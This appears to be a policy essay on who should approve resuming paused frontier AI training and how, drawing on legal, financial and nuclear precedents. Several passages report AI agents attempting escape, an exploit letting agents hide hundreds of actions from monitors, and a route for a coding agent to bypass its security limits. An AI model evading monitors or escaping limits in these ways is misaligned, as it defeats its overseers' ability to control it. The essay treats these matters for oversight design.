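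As of early December 2026, no provider is publicly known to have tried to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes notifications and regular technical discussions with providers, but mentions no such attempt. One could have happened privately, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it has accepted or rejected. The Commission also did not name the recipients of its first formal requests for safety information, which it sent in August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

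Companies also have little reason to rebut the presumption. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, and a company that sells its model as state of the art will be reluctant to argue that it isn't among the most advanced. The EU therefore has a well-specified procedure, but its experience doesn't show how officials respond when a powerful company asks them to set aside a numerical threshold.

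### How strong must the experts' view be?

Probability theory gives a way to estimate how much evidence an override to resume needs. The *weight* of a piece of evidence, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, is the chance of seeing it if restarting is safe divided by the chance of seeing it if restarting is unsafe. Evidence with a weight above 1 favours restarting. The odds after all the evidence are

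odds that restarting is safe = prior odds × weight of the failed floor × weight of the expert view

If 5% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones miss a floor, a miss multiplies the odds that restarting is safe by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Among models that miss it, an expert panel might recommend restarting 75% of the safe ones and 15% of the unsafe ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by 0.75 / 0.15 = 5. Starting from even odds, a miss followed by approval gives odds of 1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, or a 33% chance that restarting is safe. The approval would have to multiply the odds by 10 to make them even again.

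On the same figures, meeting the floor multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Missing the floor is much stronger evidence of danger than meeting it is of safety, because safe models rarely miss it and unsafe models often meet it.

Even odds are also far too low for a restart. Where a false resumption is 99 times as harmful as a false hold, the bar is a 99% chance of safety, and the expert weight needed to reach it depends heavily on how safe the restart looked before the test:

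| Chance of safety before the test | Chance after the missed floor | Expert weight needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 990 |
| 90% | 47% | 110 |
| 99% | 91% | 10 |

A panel that approves 90% of safe models would reach a weight of 990 only if it approved about one unsafe model in 1,100. By the rule of three, demonstrating that error rate would take about 3,300 unsafe cases without a mistaken approval, more than any panel will ever see. A weight of 10 is more believable, so overriding a missed floor to resume training makes sense mainly when strong evidence from before the test pointed to safety and the miss was a surprise.

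The formula also assumes that the experts know something the floor didn't measure. If a panel only rereads the same logs and judges them more favorably, its approval has a weight close to 1, and the 9% in the first row stays at about 9%. Adding members helps little if they all rely on the same briefing. Five independent experts whose views each had a weight of 5 would have a combined weight of 3,125 (5^5), but five who read the same company report may have a combined weight of little more than 5.

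Experts can respond to a missed floor by showing that the test was faulty, perhaps because the scoring software counted an ordinary network error as an escape attempt. Epistemologists, following John Pollock, call this an *undercutting* defeater. It moves the weight of the miss, which multiplies the odds that restarting is safe, from 0.1 towards 1, so at best the odds return to their level before the test. The better response is to repair the test and run it again. Separate evidence that restarting is safe, which Pollock called a *rebutting* defeater, can raise the odds above that level, so only this kind of evidence can replace a pass.

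### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky tried this kind of presumption on a large scale in its bail decisions. Judges there decide whether a defendant may go home until trial, and they can require bail, which is money held as security. Pretrial staff already had a score that predicted how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested again, but using it was optional. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a presentation by the economist Alex Albright, explains that a 2011 law required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could deviate from the default if they gave a reason.

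Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the months after the change, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain was gone by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told the magazine that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% before the law to 67% after it. The rate would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default, but the median judge overruled it about two thirds of the time. A likely reason the increase was smaller than the 13-point figure is that some defendants who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

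These figures show that a duty to give reasons does not always keep exceptions rare. Each judge both wrote the reason and ruled on it, so nobody else had to find it convincing. The figures don't show that the judges were wrong, since Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, and a judge may know things about a defendant that the score leaves out.

Blame may have encouraged the overrides. A judge may end up in the news for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but never finds out that a detained defendant was harmless. When Kentucky's judges departed from the default, they mostly did so towards detention, where mistakes are less visible. An AI company's own panel would more likely override towards restarting, because the losses from a delay are visible every day, while a mistaken restart may go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong.

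Albright found that the default did have some effect, since judges who saw the same predictions decided differently when they received different recommendations. A soft floor that labels a result "presumed unsafe" should therefore influence a panel more than the number alone would. Albright also reported in a presentation that judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. An AI panel with the same freedom could treat familiar companies more leniently than others, and a regulator could detect this only by comparing similar cases across companies.

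### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The Kentucky evidence can't show whether overriding a rule leads to better decisions than following it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) comes closer. It followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or answering calls. The firm that sold the test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier applicants' answers related to their later performance. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

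The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because the median hire left after 99 days and the firms spent weeks training each one. Hires the test rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 15%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

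Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. If managers made exceptions only when they had better information, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Across 445 managers, those who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers, even when their applicant pools were similar. In the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions didn't bring in more productive workers either.

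The study did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. Its data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to correct for both problems.

The finding should make panels wary of trusting their instincts over a measured result, but it applies only partly to AI training. The hiring test had a long record of being checked against real outcomes. No floor for AI training has a similar record, so a panel could be right to distrust a new and poorly validated number. The study also covered tens of thousands of hires, enough to reveal a pattern of poor judgement, while a handful of restart decisions would be too few to show one.

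Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, proposes that in most circumstances the results of well-validated tools should dictate decisions about detention before trial, because the tools are likely to be more accurate than judges. This comes close to a hard floor. But the argument depends on validation, and AI regulators can't yet claim that their tests are well validated. Their case for a hard floor has to rest on how much worse a false resumption is than a false hold, and on the pressure that expert panels will face.

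### Sentencing after *Booker*

American federal sentencing went from a nearly hard rule to a soft one in January 2005. Since 1987, guidelines had given judges a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record, and judges had to stay within the range unless the case had a feature that the guidelines didn't adequately address. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, because the mandatory version let judges increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. Judges still had to calculate the range and explain their sentences.

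According to the US Sentencing Commission, about 72% of sentences were within the guideline range in the months before mid-2004, when a related ruling first put the guidelines in doubt. The share fell to about 62% soon after *Booker* and to about 51% by 2013. Prosecutors requested many of the lower sentences, often for defendants who had cooperated, so judges didn't cause all of the decline.

The legal scholar Crystal Yang (2014) linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them. She found that disparities due to which judge a defendant drew had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Judges appointed after *Booker* also seemed less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system. An AI panel could drift in the same way when new members replace the original ones, even if the rule stays the same.

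Sentencing evidence can show whether decisions became less consistent, but not whether they became worse, because nobody can measure the correct sentence. Some of the variation may reflect judges responding sensibly to differences between cases that the guidelines ignored. Even so, inconsistency is a problem in itself for a resumption test, because if two companies miss the same floor by the same amount and only one restarts, the other will reasonably want to know why.

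The Supreme Court said in its later decision in *Gall v. United States* (2007) that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one. By the same rule, overriding a result of 0.11% against a limit of 0.1% might require one solid piece of new evidence, while a result of 1% might not be open to override at all. This fits the odds calculation, because a large miss has a weight much further below 1 than a narrow one.

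### Reasons on paper: comply or explain

Since the Cadbury report of 1992, companies listed in London have had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they don't. The code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. Other European countries adopted similar codes, so many companies have now explained in writing why they departed from a rule.

Many of those reasons were poor. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the advisory firm RiskMetrics, found that companies gave inadequate explanations for more than 60% of the departures it examined, and that some reported the departure without explaining it.

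More encouragingly, Arcot and Bruno (2007) found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed those that complied fully. Good explanations seem to identify companies that the standard rule did not suit. A flexible rule can therefore work better than a rigid one if someone separates real reasons from boilerplate.

Under these codes, that job falls to shareholders, who can sell their shares or vote against directors but can't reject an explanation. MacNeil and Li (2006) found signs that investors were more tolerant of non-compliance when a company's shares had performed well. Shareholders would be even worse judges of a decision to restart AI training, because they profit from the restart while the public bears much of the risk. The company codes concern routine matters, and directors might write more carefully about a decision that could cause a disaster. But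 they would be just as tempted to use a lawyer's stock paragraph when their real reason was commercial.

### Safeguards for an override

A panel that overrides the numerical floor to let training resume should name evidence that the floor didn't measure, explain why that evidence is more likely if restarting is safe than if it isn't, and estimate the remaining danger. The Commission's demand for "objective, detailed and new reasons" is a good starting point. The rule should also exclude some grounds, such as the cost of the delay or a rival's progress. The Commission disregards safeguards because it is deciding whether a model has risks to manage, but a panel deciding whether to restart has to consider containment. It should accept a new safeguard only if testers have measured how well it works.

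Publication lets people outside the panel compare its reasons with the evidence. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that nobody requires AI companies to disclose, as decisions, their choices about what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. Standard categories for overrides would make it harder to hide a judgement in a technical report and would let outsiders count how often each ground appeared. The company should publish before it restarts, which OpenAI did not do in October. Publication isn't enough if no reader has the power to act, as company codes show.

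A reviewer should be able to reject the override before training restarts, unlike an appeals court, which usually corrects a decision later. Some regimes would go further and require several authorities to agree. The reviewer also needs a standard to apply. *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how judges use risk tools, points out that criminal justice lacks the rules found elsewhere in law on assessment criteria, peer review and standards of judicial review. A reviewer who only checks that the panel wrote something down will approve almost everything, while repeating the entire assessment will be slow. A workable middle course is to check whether the cited evidence is new, independent of the failed test, and strong enough given how far the result fell short of the floor.

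An override should also expire. It could cover a single training run and lapse after 30 days, after the run has used a set amount of computation, or as soon as an assumption in the record proves false. Similarly, the EU requires a provider to notify the Commission again when facts change. Without expiry, a decision about one model in one sandbox could become standing permission for its successors. When an override expires, the company has to stop and gather evidence again, but it can save the run's progress and continue later.

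A cap on the number of overrides would stop a panel from approving them routinely, as Kentucky's judges did, but it would block justified overrides as well as unjustified ones. If a safe developer seeks four restarts a year and each model has a 23% chance of missing at least one of five floors, it will need more than one override in about 22% of years. A limit of one a year would then cause false holds. Some panels might also treat the cap as a quota to use up. It is better to have frequent overrides trigger an outside investigation, which might find a lax panel or a badly set floor. A badly set floor should be amended for everyone.

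Scoring the experts' decisions against later outcomes would show whether their judgement deserves trust, but this is hard when decisions are rare. Ten overrides without an incident are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, so they cannot confirm a promised rate of 1%. Overrides that keep training paused are even harder to score, because nobody observes what would have happened if it had restarted. The panel can partly solve this problem by making smaller predictions that testers can check within weeks, such as "agents will attempt escape in fewer than 0.1% of runs over the next month". If a panel approves a restart based on ten such predictions and four are wrong, the regulator has a reason to stop accepting its overrides, even if no disaster has followed.

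## Dual-key decisions

Under a dual-key rule, two separate authorities must agree to every restart, even when the model has met all its floors. This gives each of them a broader veto than a reviewer who can only reject overrides. The name comes from nuclear weapons. Between 1959 and 1963 the United States based 60 Thor missiles in Britain, and launching one required a British officer and an American officer, each with a key.

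Once training has restarted, either authority can stop it alone. If stopping also required both authorities, one that changed its mind a week after the restart would need the other's consent to stop it.

### What a second key adds

Two authorities make false resumptions rarer and false holds more common, just as combining a floor with an expert panel does, and both effects again shrink as their errors overlap. If *e* is each authority's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

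chance that both err = *e*² + *ρ* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

chance that at least one errs = 2*e* − chance that both err

With an error rate of 10% each, the figures are:

| | Unsafe restart approved | Safe restart refused |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 10% | 10% |
| Two keys, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Two keys, correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two keys, identical errors | 10% | 10% |

In every row, the second key adds as many points to false holds as it takes off false resumptions. It is therefore worth having when

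*q* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × *H*

where *q* is the chance, before either authority looks at the case, that restarting is unsafe, and *R* and *H* are again the costs of a false resumption and a false hold. If a false resumption is 99 times as harmful, the second key pays for itself whenever *q* is above 1%. Correlation reduces the benefit but doesn't move this break-even point, as long as it affects both kinds of error equally. A regime could sensibly require one authority for small, routine restarts and two for the largest runs.

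The same formula applies to decisions to stop a run. If each authority would miss a developing danger 10% of the time and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the danger would go unstopped 5.5% of the time if either authority could stop the run alone, and 14.5% of the time if both had to agree. Letting either stop the run also produces more false alarms, but these do fairly little harm because the developer can save its progress. The authority that stops a run should still have to publish its reasons within days, since training can't restart without its agreement.

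This assumes that adding a second authority doesn't change how the first behaves. If each relaxes because the other is checking, and wrongly approves unsafe restarts 25% of the time instead of 10%, the pair approves them 15.6% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 10% for one careful authority. Requiring both to record their decisions before seeing the other's would remove some of the temptation to rely on the other's check.

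### Who should hold the keys

The simplest arrangement is to give one key to the developer and the other to a national regulator, because it needs no treaty. But the developer will have decided to restart before it asks for permission, so nearly all the protection comes from the regulator, which depends on the developer for most of its evidence. The developer's key matters mainly when a government wants a restart more than the company does, for instance because a rival state is catching up.

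If a technical body and a political one each hold a key, the first can estimate the danger and the second can decide how much of it to accept. This would also build the Statement on Superintelligence's demand for public support into the procedure, since an elected body could refuse a restart that scientists considered safe. But politicians have little basis for disagreeing with experts about safety, so they may refuse or approve a restart for other reasons.

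Two rival states have the strongest motive to find each other's mistakes. American officials would look hard for flaws in a Chinese training run, and Chinese officials would do the same for an American one, so neither would be likely to accept the other's excuses. They would also have a motive to refuse safe restarts, because each could gain from delaying the other. Suppose a state's own regulator approves 90% of its developers' safe restarts and the rival approves only 60%. If both must approve and their decisions are independent, 46% of safe restarts will be blocked (1 − 0.9 × 0.6). Each state would also have to show the other's inspectors how its most valuable models work, which neither will want to do.

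Rival states seem best suited to deciding jointly on the largest jumps in capability, where a mistake by one could harm both. For ordinary restarts, a regulator and a separate technical body would refuse less often for strategic reasons.

### What makes two keys independent

Authorities' errors are correlated when they have a common cause, most likely shared data. Suppose that in 5% of unsafe cases the developer's evidence is so misleading that everyone who relies on it approves, and that otherwise each authority errs independently. If each wrongly approves 10% of unsafe restarts overall, two authorities will both approve 5.3%. Adding a third lowers this only to 5.0%. Going lower requires someone to collect evidence the developer didn't supply.

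A second authority with secret tests would catch some models that had learned to pass the company's own tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs its safety benchmark privately and keeps reserve sets of questions so that it can rotate them. Google DeepMind researchers wrote in a related post that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

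Funding is another common cause. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake in one relationship would find it hard to refuse a restart worth billions to its client.

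METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and AISI, the British government institute. Not taking money from AI companies makes METR a better candidate for a key, but if AISI held the other key, it would be helping to fund METR.

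CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator may soften a harsh report if it expects to lose the next contract, and one unwilling to soften its reports may not be hired in the first place. A regulator could remove both problems by assigning evaluators from a licensed list.

Independence can also conflict with access. An evaluator needs to see training code, internal messages and unreleased models to gather its own evidence, and a company will usually demand confidentiality in return. As a result, the outsiders who know most are often the least free to publish. A keyholder with the power to refuse a restart could manage with less freedom to publish than a critic needs, because it can refuse without revealing trade secrets.

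### How near the AI companies have come

In 2026 several AI companies let outsiders examine their internal work for the first time. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how the company monitored its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could speak to some technical staff and read internal code and documents on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

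The outside evaluators found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its security limits and act with its user's full permissions. A second keyholder should supply this sort of evidence, because OpenAI's safety argument relied on the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive parts of the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently.

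OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Checking would have been much easier than the original review, since they could have retried the same exploits. OpenAI restarted in October, three weeks before the summary appeared. A modest dual-key rule could have required METR and Redwood to confirm the fixes before the restart.

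On 16 November OpenAI announced a wider programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Embedded* assessors work inside a company, whereas ordinary outside testers can usually try only a finished model.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
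| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

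Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, is the source for these limits. He welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a keyholder would most need to know. In September, Sam Altman had promised outsiders access like an employee's. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, quotes the founder of a safety research group objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

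Time is another limit. Apollo's team of six has four months and Transluce has six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents they considered much less reliable than human researchers. A keyholder with six days and a large volume of logs would have to approve on trust or refuse out of caution.

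Apollo did win one useful right, to explain publicly what conditions and limits applied to its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". METR had less freedom in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

Anthropic has gone further by embedding outside evaluators. Amodei pledged this on 12 September, and on 15 October the company announced that a METR team had started work. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

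In METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That is a sensible worry, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

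As the companies and assessors describe them, none of these arrangements lets an outsider block a restart. Anthropic's post on Accenture says that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the parallel is imperfect. Unlike those examiners, the evaluators have no regulator behind them. The Federal Reserve could refuse Citigroup's capital plan, but METR can only publish its objection and hope that embarrassment, customers or a government will make the company act on it.

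### Amodei's proposal of 30 November

Amodei (2026) proposes such a regulator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei calls a pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he offers no procedure for ending one. But if a government can block a training run, the run can proceed only if the government allows it.

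The company would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers, as well as other national security risks. If the government found the risk unacceptable, it could block release, internal use or training, subject to a defined administrative process. UA.News mentions only a power to ban releases, which would be much weaker because a dangerous model can escape or do harm before release.

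Hot Air describes a decision split between developer and regulator, with better evidence than usual. The regulator could draw on the company's risk assessment, tests by bodies the company didn't appoint, and embedded evaluators who had watched the work. But "unacceptable" has no numerical floor, and because the regulator has a power to block rather than a duty to approve, training can proceed if an overworked agency does nothing.

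Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, extendable by a qualified agency, before a new model can help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety research. The default is to hold during the wait and to proceed once it expires, regardless of what anyone has learned. Requiring the agency to certify that it had studied the model would make the end of the wait depend on an expert determination.

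Freedom Bunker also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI company, who objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. A dual key partly answers this, because a regulator that holds only one key can't start anything. The regulator can still refuse for bad reasons, so the administrative process and a right of appeal matter. Hot Air complains that the safety organisations likely to become auditors share funders and personal ties with Anthropic. Conflict-of-interest rules could address this if they covered past funding as well as current contracts.

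Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) made a more basic objection to Amodei's first essay in September, asking whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The new plan addresses part of this objection by giving government the final decision. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the risk reports and audits will constrain companies, since a company could game a risk report fairly easily. That is a reason to rely mostly on separate testing.

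Anthropic's current delay is a single-key decision, because Anthropic alone will judge whether it has made enough progress to start pretraining in January. It could ask the METR team already in its offices to agree in writing before it starts.

### A key for experts and a key for every state

A proposal on an online AI safety forum combines a dual-key decision with compute thresholds. Above a lower threshold, inspectors with no past or present conflict of interest would monitor a training run and could pause it if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer could appeal. Above a higher threshold, the agreement would forbid the run unless a supermajority of an international expert board found the developer's safety case convincing and the representatives of all member states agreed to the run.

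The limit applies to the whole *compute graph*, meaning every computation that contributed to the model, including the training of earlier models that it builds on or that generated its data. A developer therefore can't stay under a limit of 10^25 FLOP by splitting the work into stages. If it uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model and 5 × 10^24 on further training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25.

Suppose, for illustration, that nine experts and nine states vote, each wrongly refuses a safe run 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. An expert board that needs six of its nine votes would wrongly refuse only 0.8% of safe runs. Nine states that must be unanimous would wrongly refuse 61% (1 − 0.9^9). Nearly all the wrong refusals therefore come from the states, and each additional state makes approval harder.

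There is a case for requiring unanimity, because a catastrophe would cross borders and each state has grounds to claim a veto over a risk to its own people. But unanimity also lets one government with an unrelated grievance, such as a dispute over fishing rights, stop a run that every expert considers safe. The rule could instead require a large majority of states, including the United States and China. Smaller states would lose their individual vetoes, but the agreement would be less likely to collapse over a failure to approve safe runs.

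The proposal also does not require a run to achieve any measured safety result. Its numbers determine who needs permission, and the decision depends on whether the experts find the safety case convincing.

### Japan's reactors and the price of consent

Japan has used something close to a dual-key system since the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The Nuclear Regulation Authority must approve a reactor under standards introduced in 2013. Operators then wait for the consent of the host town and the prefecture's governor. No statute requires that consent, but operators treat it as binding.

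By the end of 2025 the regulator had approved 18 reactors, and 14 of them had restarted. Local consent came quickly at the Sendai plant, where the regulator approved the first reactor in September 2014 and the governor agreed in November. The reactor restarted the following August. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa the regulator approved two reactors in December 2017, but the governor of Niigata didn't agree until November 2025. One of them, Unit 6, restarted in January 2026.

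The regulator itself, rather than local politics, caused about a third of this eight-year deadlock. It barred the operator, TEPCO, from running the plant between 2021 and late 2023 after finding serious security failures, such as an employee entering the control room with a colleague's identity card. Inspectors discovered these failures after the technical approval, so the plant might already have been running by then if the governor had agreed in 2017.

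Local consent also brings in evidence that the regulator doesn't review, such as evacuation plans. The regulator approved the Tokai 2 reactor in 2018, but in 2021 a court blocked its operation because the evacuation plans were inadequate for the more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometres. An AI regime could divide the work similarly, with one authority examining the model and the other assessing whether hospitals, power grids and software companies could cope if it escaped.

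The drawback is that a party whose consent is required can bargain over it. In October 2025, weeks before the governor's decision, TEPCO offered Niigata about 100 billion yen, roughly $650 million. People who live beside a reactor bear a risk for the benefit of customers in Tokyo, so paying them is defensible. But the payment did not make the plant safer, and consent that depends on it is weak evidence of safety. Between rival states, the bargaining could involve export controls on chips, and a government that badly wanted them lifted might approve an unsafe run in exchange.

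The best protection against both deadlock and bargaining is a list of permitted reasons for refusal. Each authority could refuse only on grounds of safety or preparedness, and would have to publish its reasons by a deadline, along with what would change its decision. A state could still present a trade demand as a safety concern, but it would have to identify a specific defect that the developer could fix. Appointing a tie-breaker would be worse, because anyone who can restart training over a keyholder's objection effectively makes the decision alone.

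### Failing banks: three signatures in a weekend

American law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to deal with a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least. Officials can override this rule if following it would seriously threaten the financial system. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the override, and the Treasury Secretary must then approve it after consulting the President.

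Congress created the exception in 1991, and officials first used it in September 2008. The Treasury Secretary has approved it at least five times, including in 2008 for Wachovia, Citigroup and a guarantee of banks' new debts, and in March 2023 for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. The seventeen years without use suggest that requiring several signatures can keep an override rare, although few large banks failed in those years.

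Requiring several approvals didn't cause deadlock. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, and by Sunday evening the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards and the Treasury had agreed to protect all its depositors. The FDIC later estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank cost about $16.3 billion. The decision to support Wachovia's sale to Citigroup, also made over a weekend, turned out to be unnecessary, because within days Wells Fargo offered to buy the bank without government help.

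The decision was so fast that the signatures weren't very independent. All three bodies were responding to the same panic, using the same figures, and had to decide before Monday morning. AI authorities could face similar pressure if news broke that a rival state had overtaken their own companies. A minimum interval between the request and the second decision would help, and a training run can wait a week more easily than a bank that has run out of money.

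The law also requires the Government Accountability Office to review each use of the exception afterwards. The review can't undo a mistake, but the officials know that somebody with access to the files will examine their reasons. An override to resume training should face at least as much scrutiny.

### Does a second key ever refuse?

Britain's *double lock* on surveillance applies to every case. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's decision to authorise an intrusive warrant, such as one to intercept someone's calls, usually needs approval from a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, before the warrant takes effect. In an emergency the minister can act first, but the judge must decide within three working days. A judge who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can ask the head commissioner to review the refusal.

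The judges refuse well under 1% of applications, a handful a year out of several thousand, according to the head commissioner's annual reports. Critics call the review a rubber stamp. Defenders reply that officials prepare stronger applications, and drop weak ones, because they know a judge will read them.

The refusal rate doesn't show whether a reviewer judges well. A reviewer who refuses 0.2% of applications could be a perfect judge who receives one unjustified application in every 500, or a very poor judge who receives one in every 20 and catches 4% of them. The rate of outright refusals also understates a reviewer's influence. In 2016 the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance considered 1,752 applications and completely rejected only nine, about 0.5%, but it modified 339, or 19%, and rejected parts of another 26.

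An AI regime should therefore record every condition, withdrawal and request for more evidence, as well as every refusal. It could also test its keyholders by mixing deliberately flawed safety cases in with real ones. If a keyholder caught all 20 of 20 flawed cases, that would support a claim that it catches at least 86% of flaws of that kind. Restarts after a pause are so rare that a fake one would stand out. But OpenAI now requires a safety case for every research job that uses agents, so a second reviewer would see enough routine cases to hide the planted ones.

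## Changing a floor when the evidence changes

Planting flawed safety cases tests the people who must approve resuming training. The floors need checking too, because a floor that tracked danger well when a regulator set it may track it poorly as models change. When that happens, experts can override the floor case by case, or the regulator can amend it.

If a regime lets its panel override a floor but not change it, the floor weakens over time. Suppose a bug in the scoring software makes safe models miss the floor, and the panel overrides the result each time. By the fifth case, the staff will have a template for the approval, and a sixth company whose agents really did try to escape can use it too. The written limit will still be 0.1%, but nobody outside the panel will know what limit the panel applies in practice.

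A regime that can only amend its floors reacts late. If an amendment takes six months, a company with a safe model loses six months to a bug that someone might have fixed in an afternoon. The delay is worse when a floor has become too easy, because dangerous models keep passing it until the amendment takes effect, unless the experts refuse them. A regime therefore needs both amendments and overrides, and a rule that connects them. For example, a second override for the same reason could require the regulator to consider an amendment.

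### How good tests go wrong

Even a respected benchmark, a problem set on which developers compare their models, can turn out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real software bugs, using automated tests to check each fix. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, the 27.6% that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

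These two faults distort scores in opposite directions. About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, had faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved every problem would score below 84% and never cross a regulator's capability threshold of 85%. A much weaker model, meanwhile, could do well on problems it had memorised.

OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, which is a good place to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems that models pass. A safety floor would attract similarly one-sided scrutiny, since a company has much more reason to look for errors in a test it failed than in one it passed. An independent auditor should therefore check a sample of passes as well.

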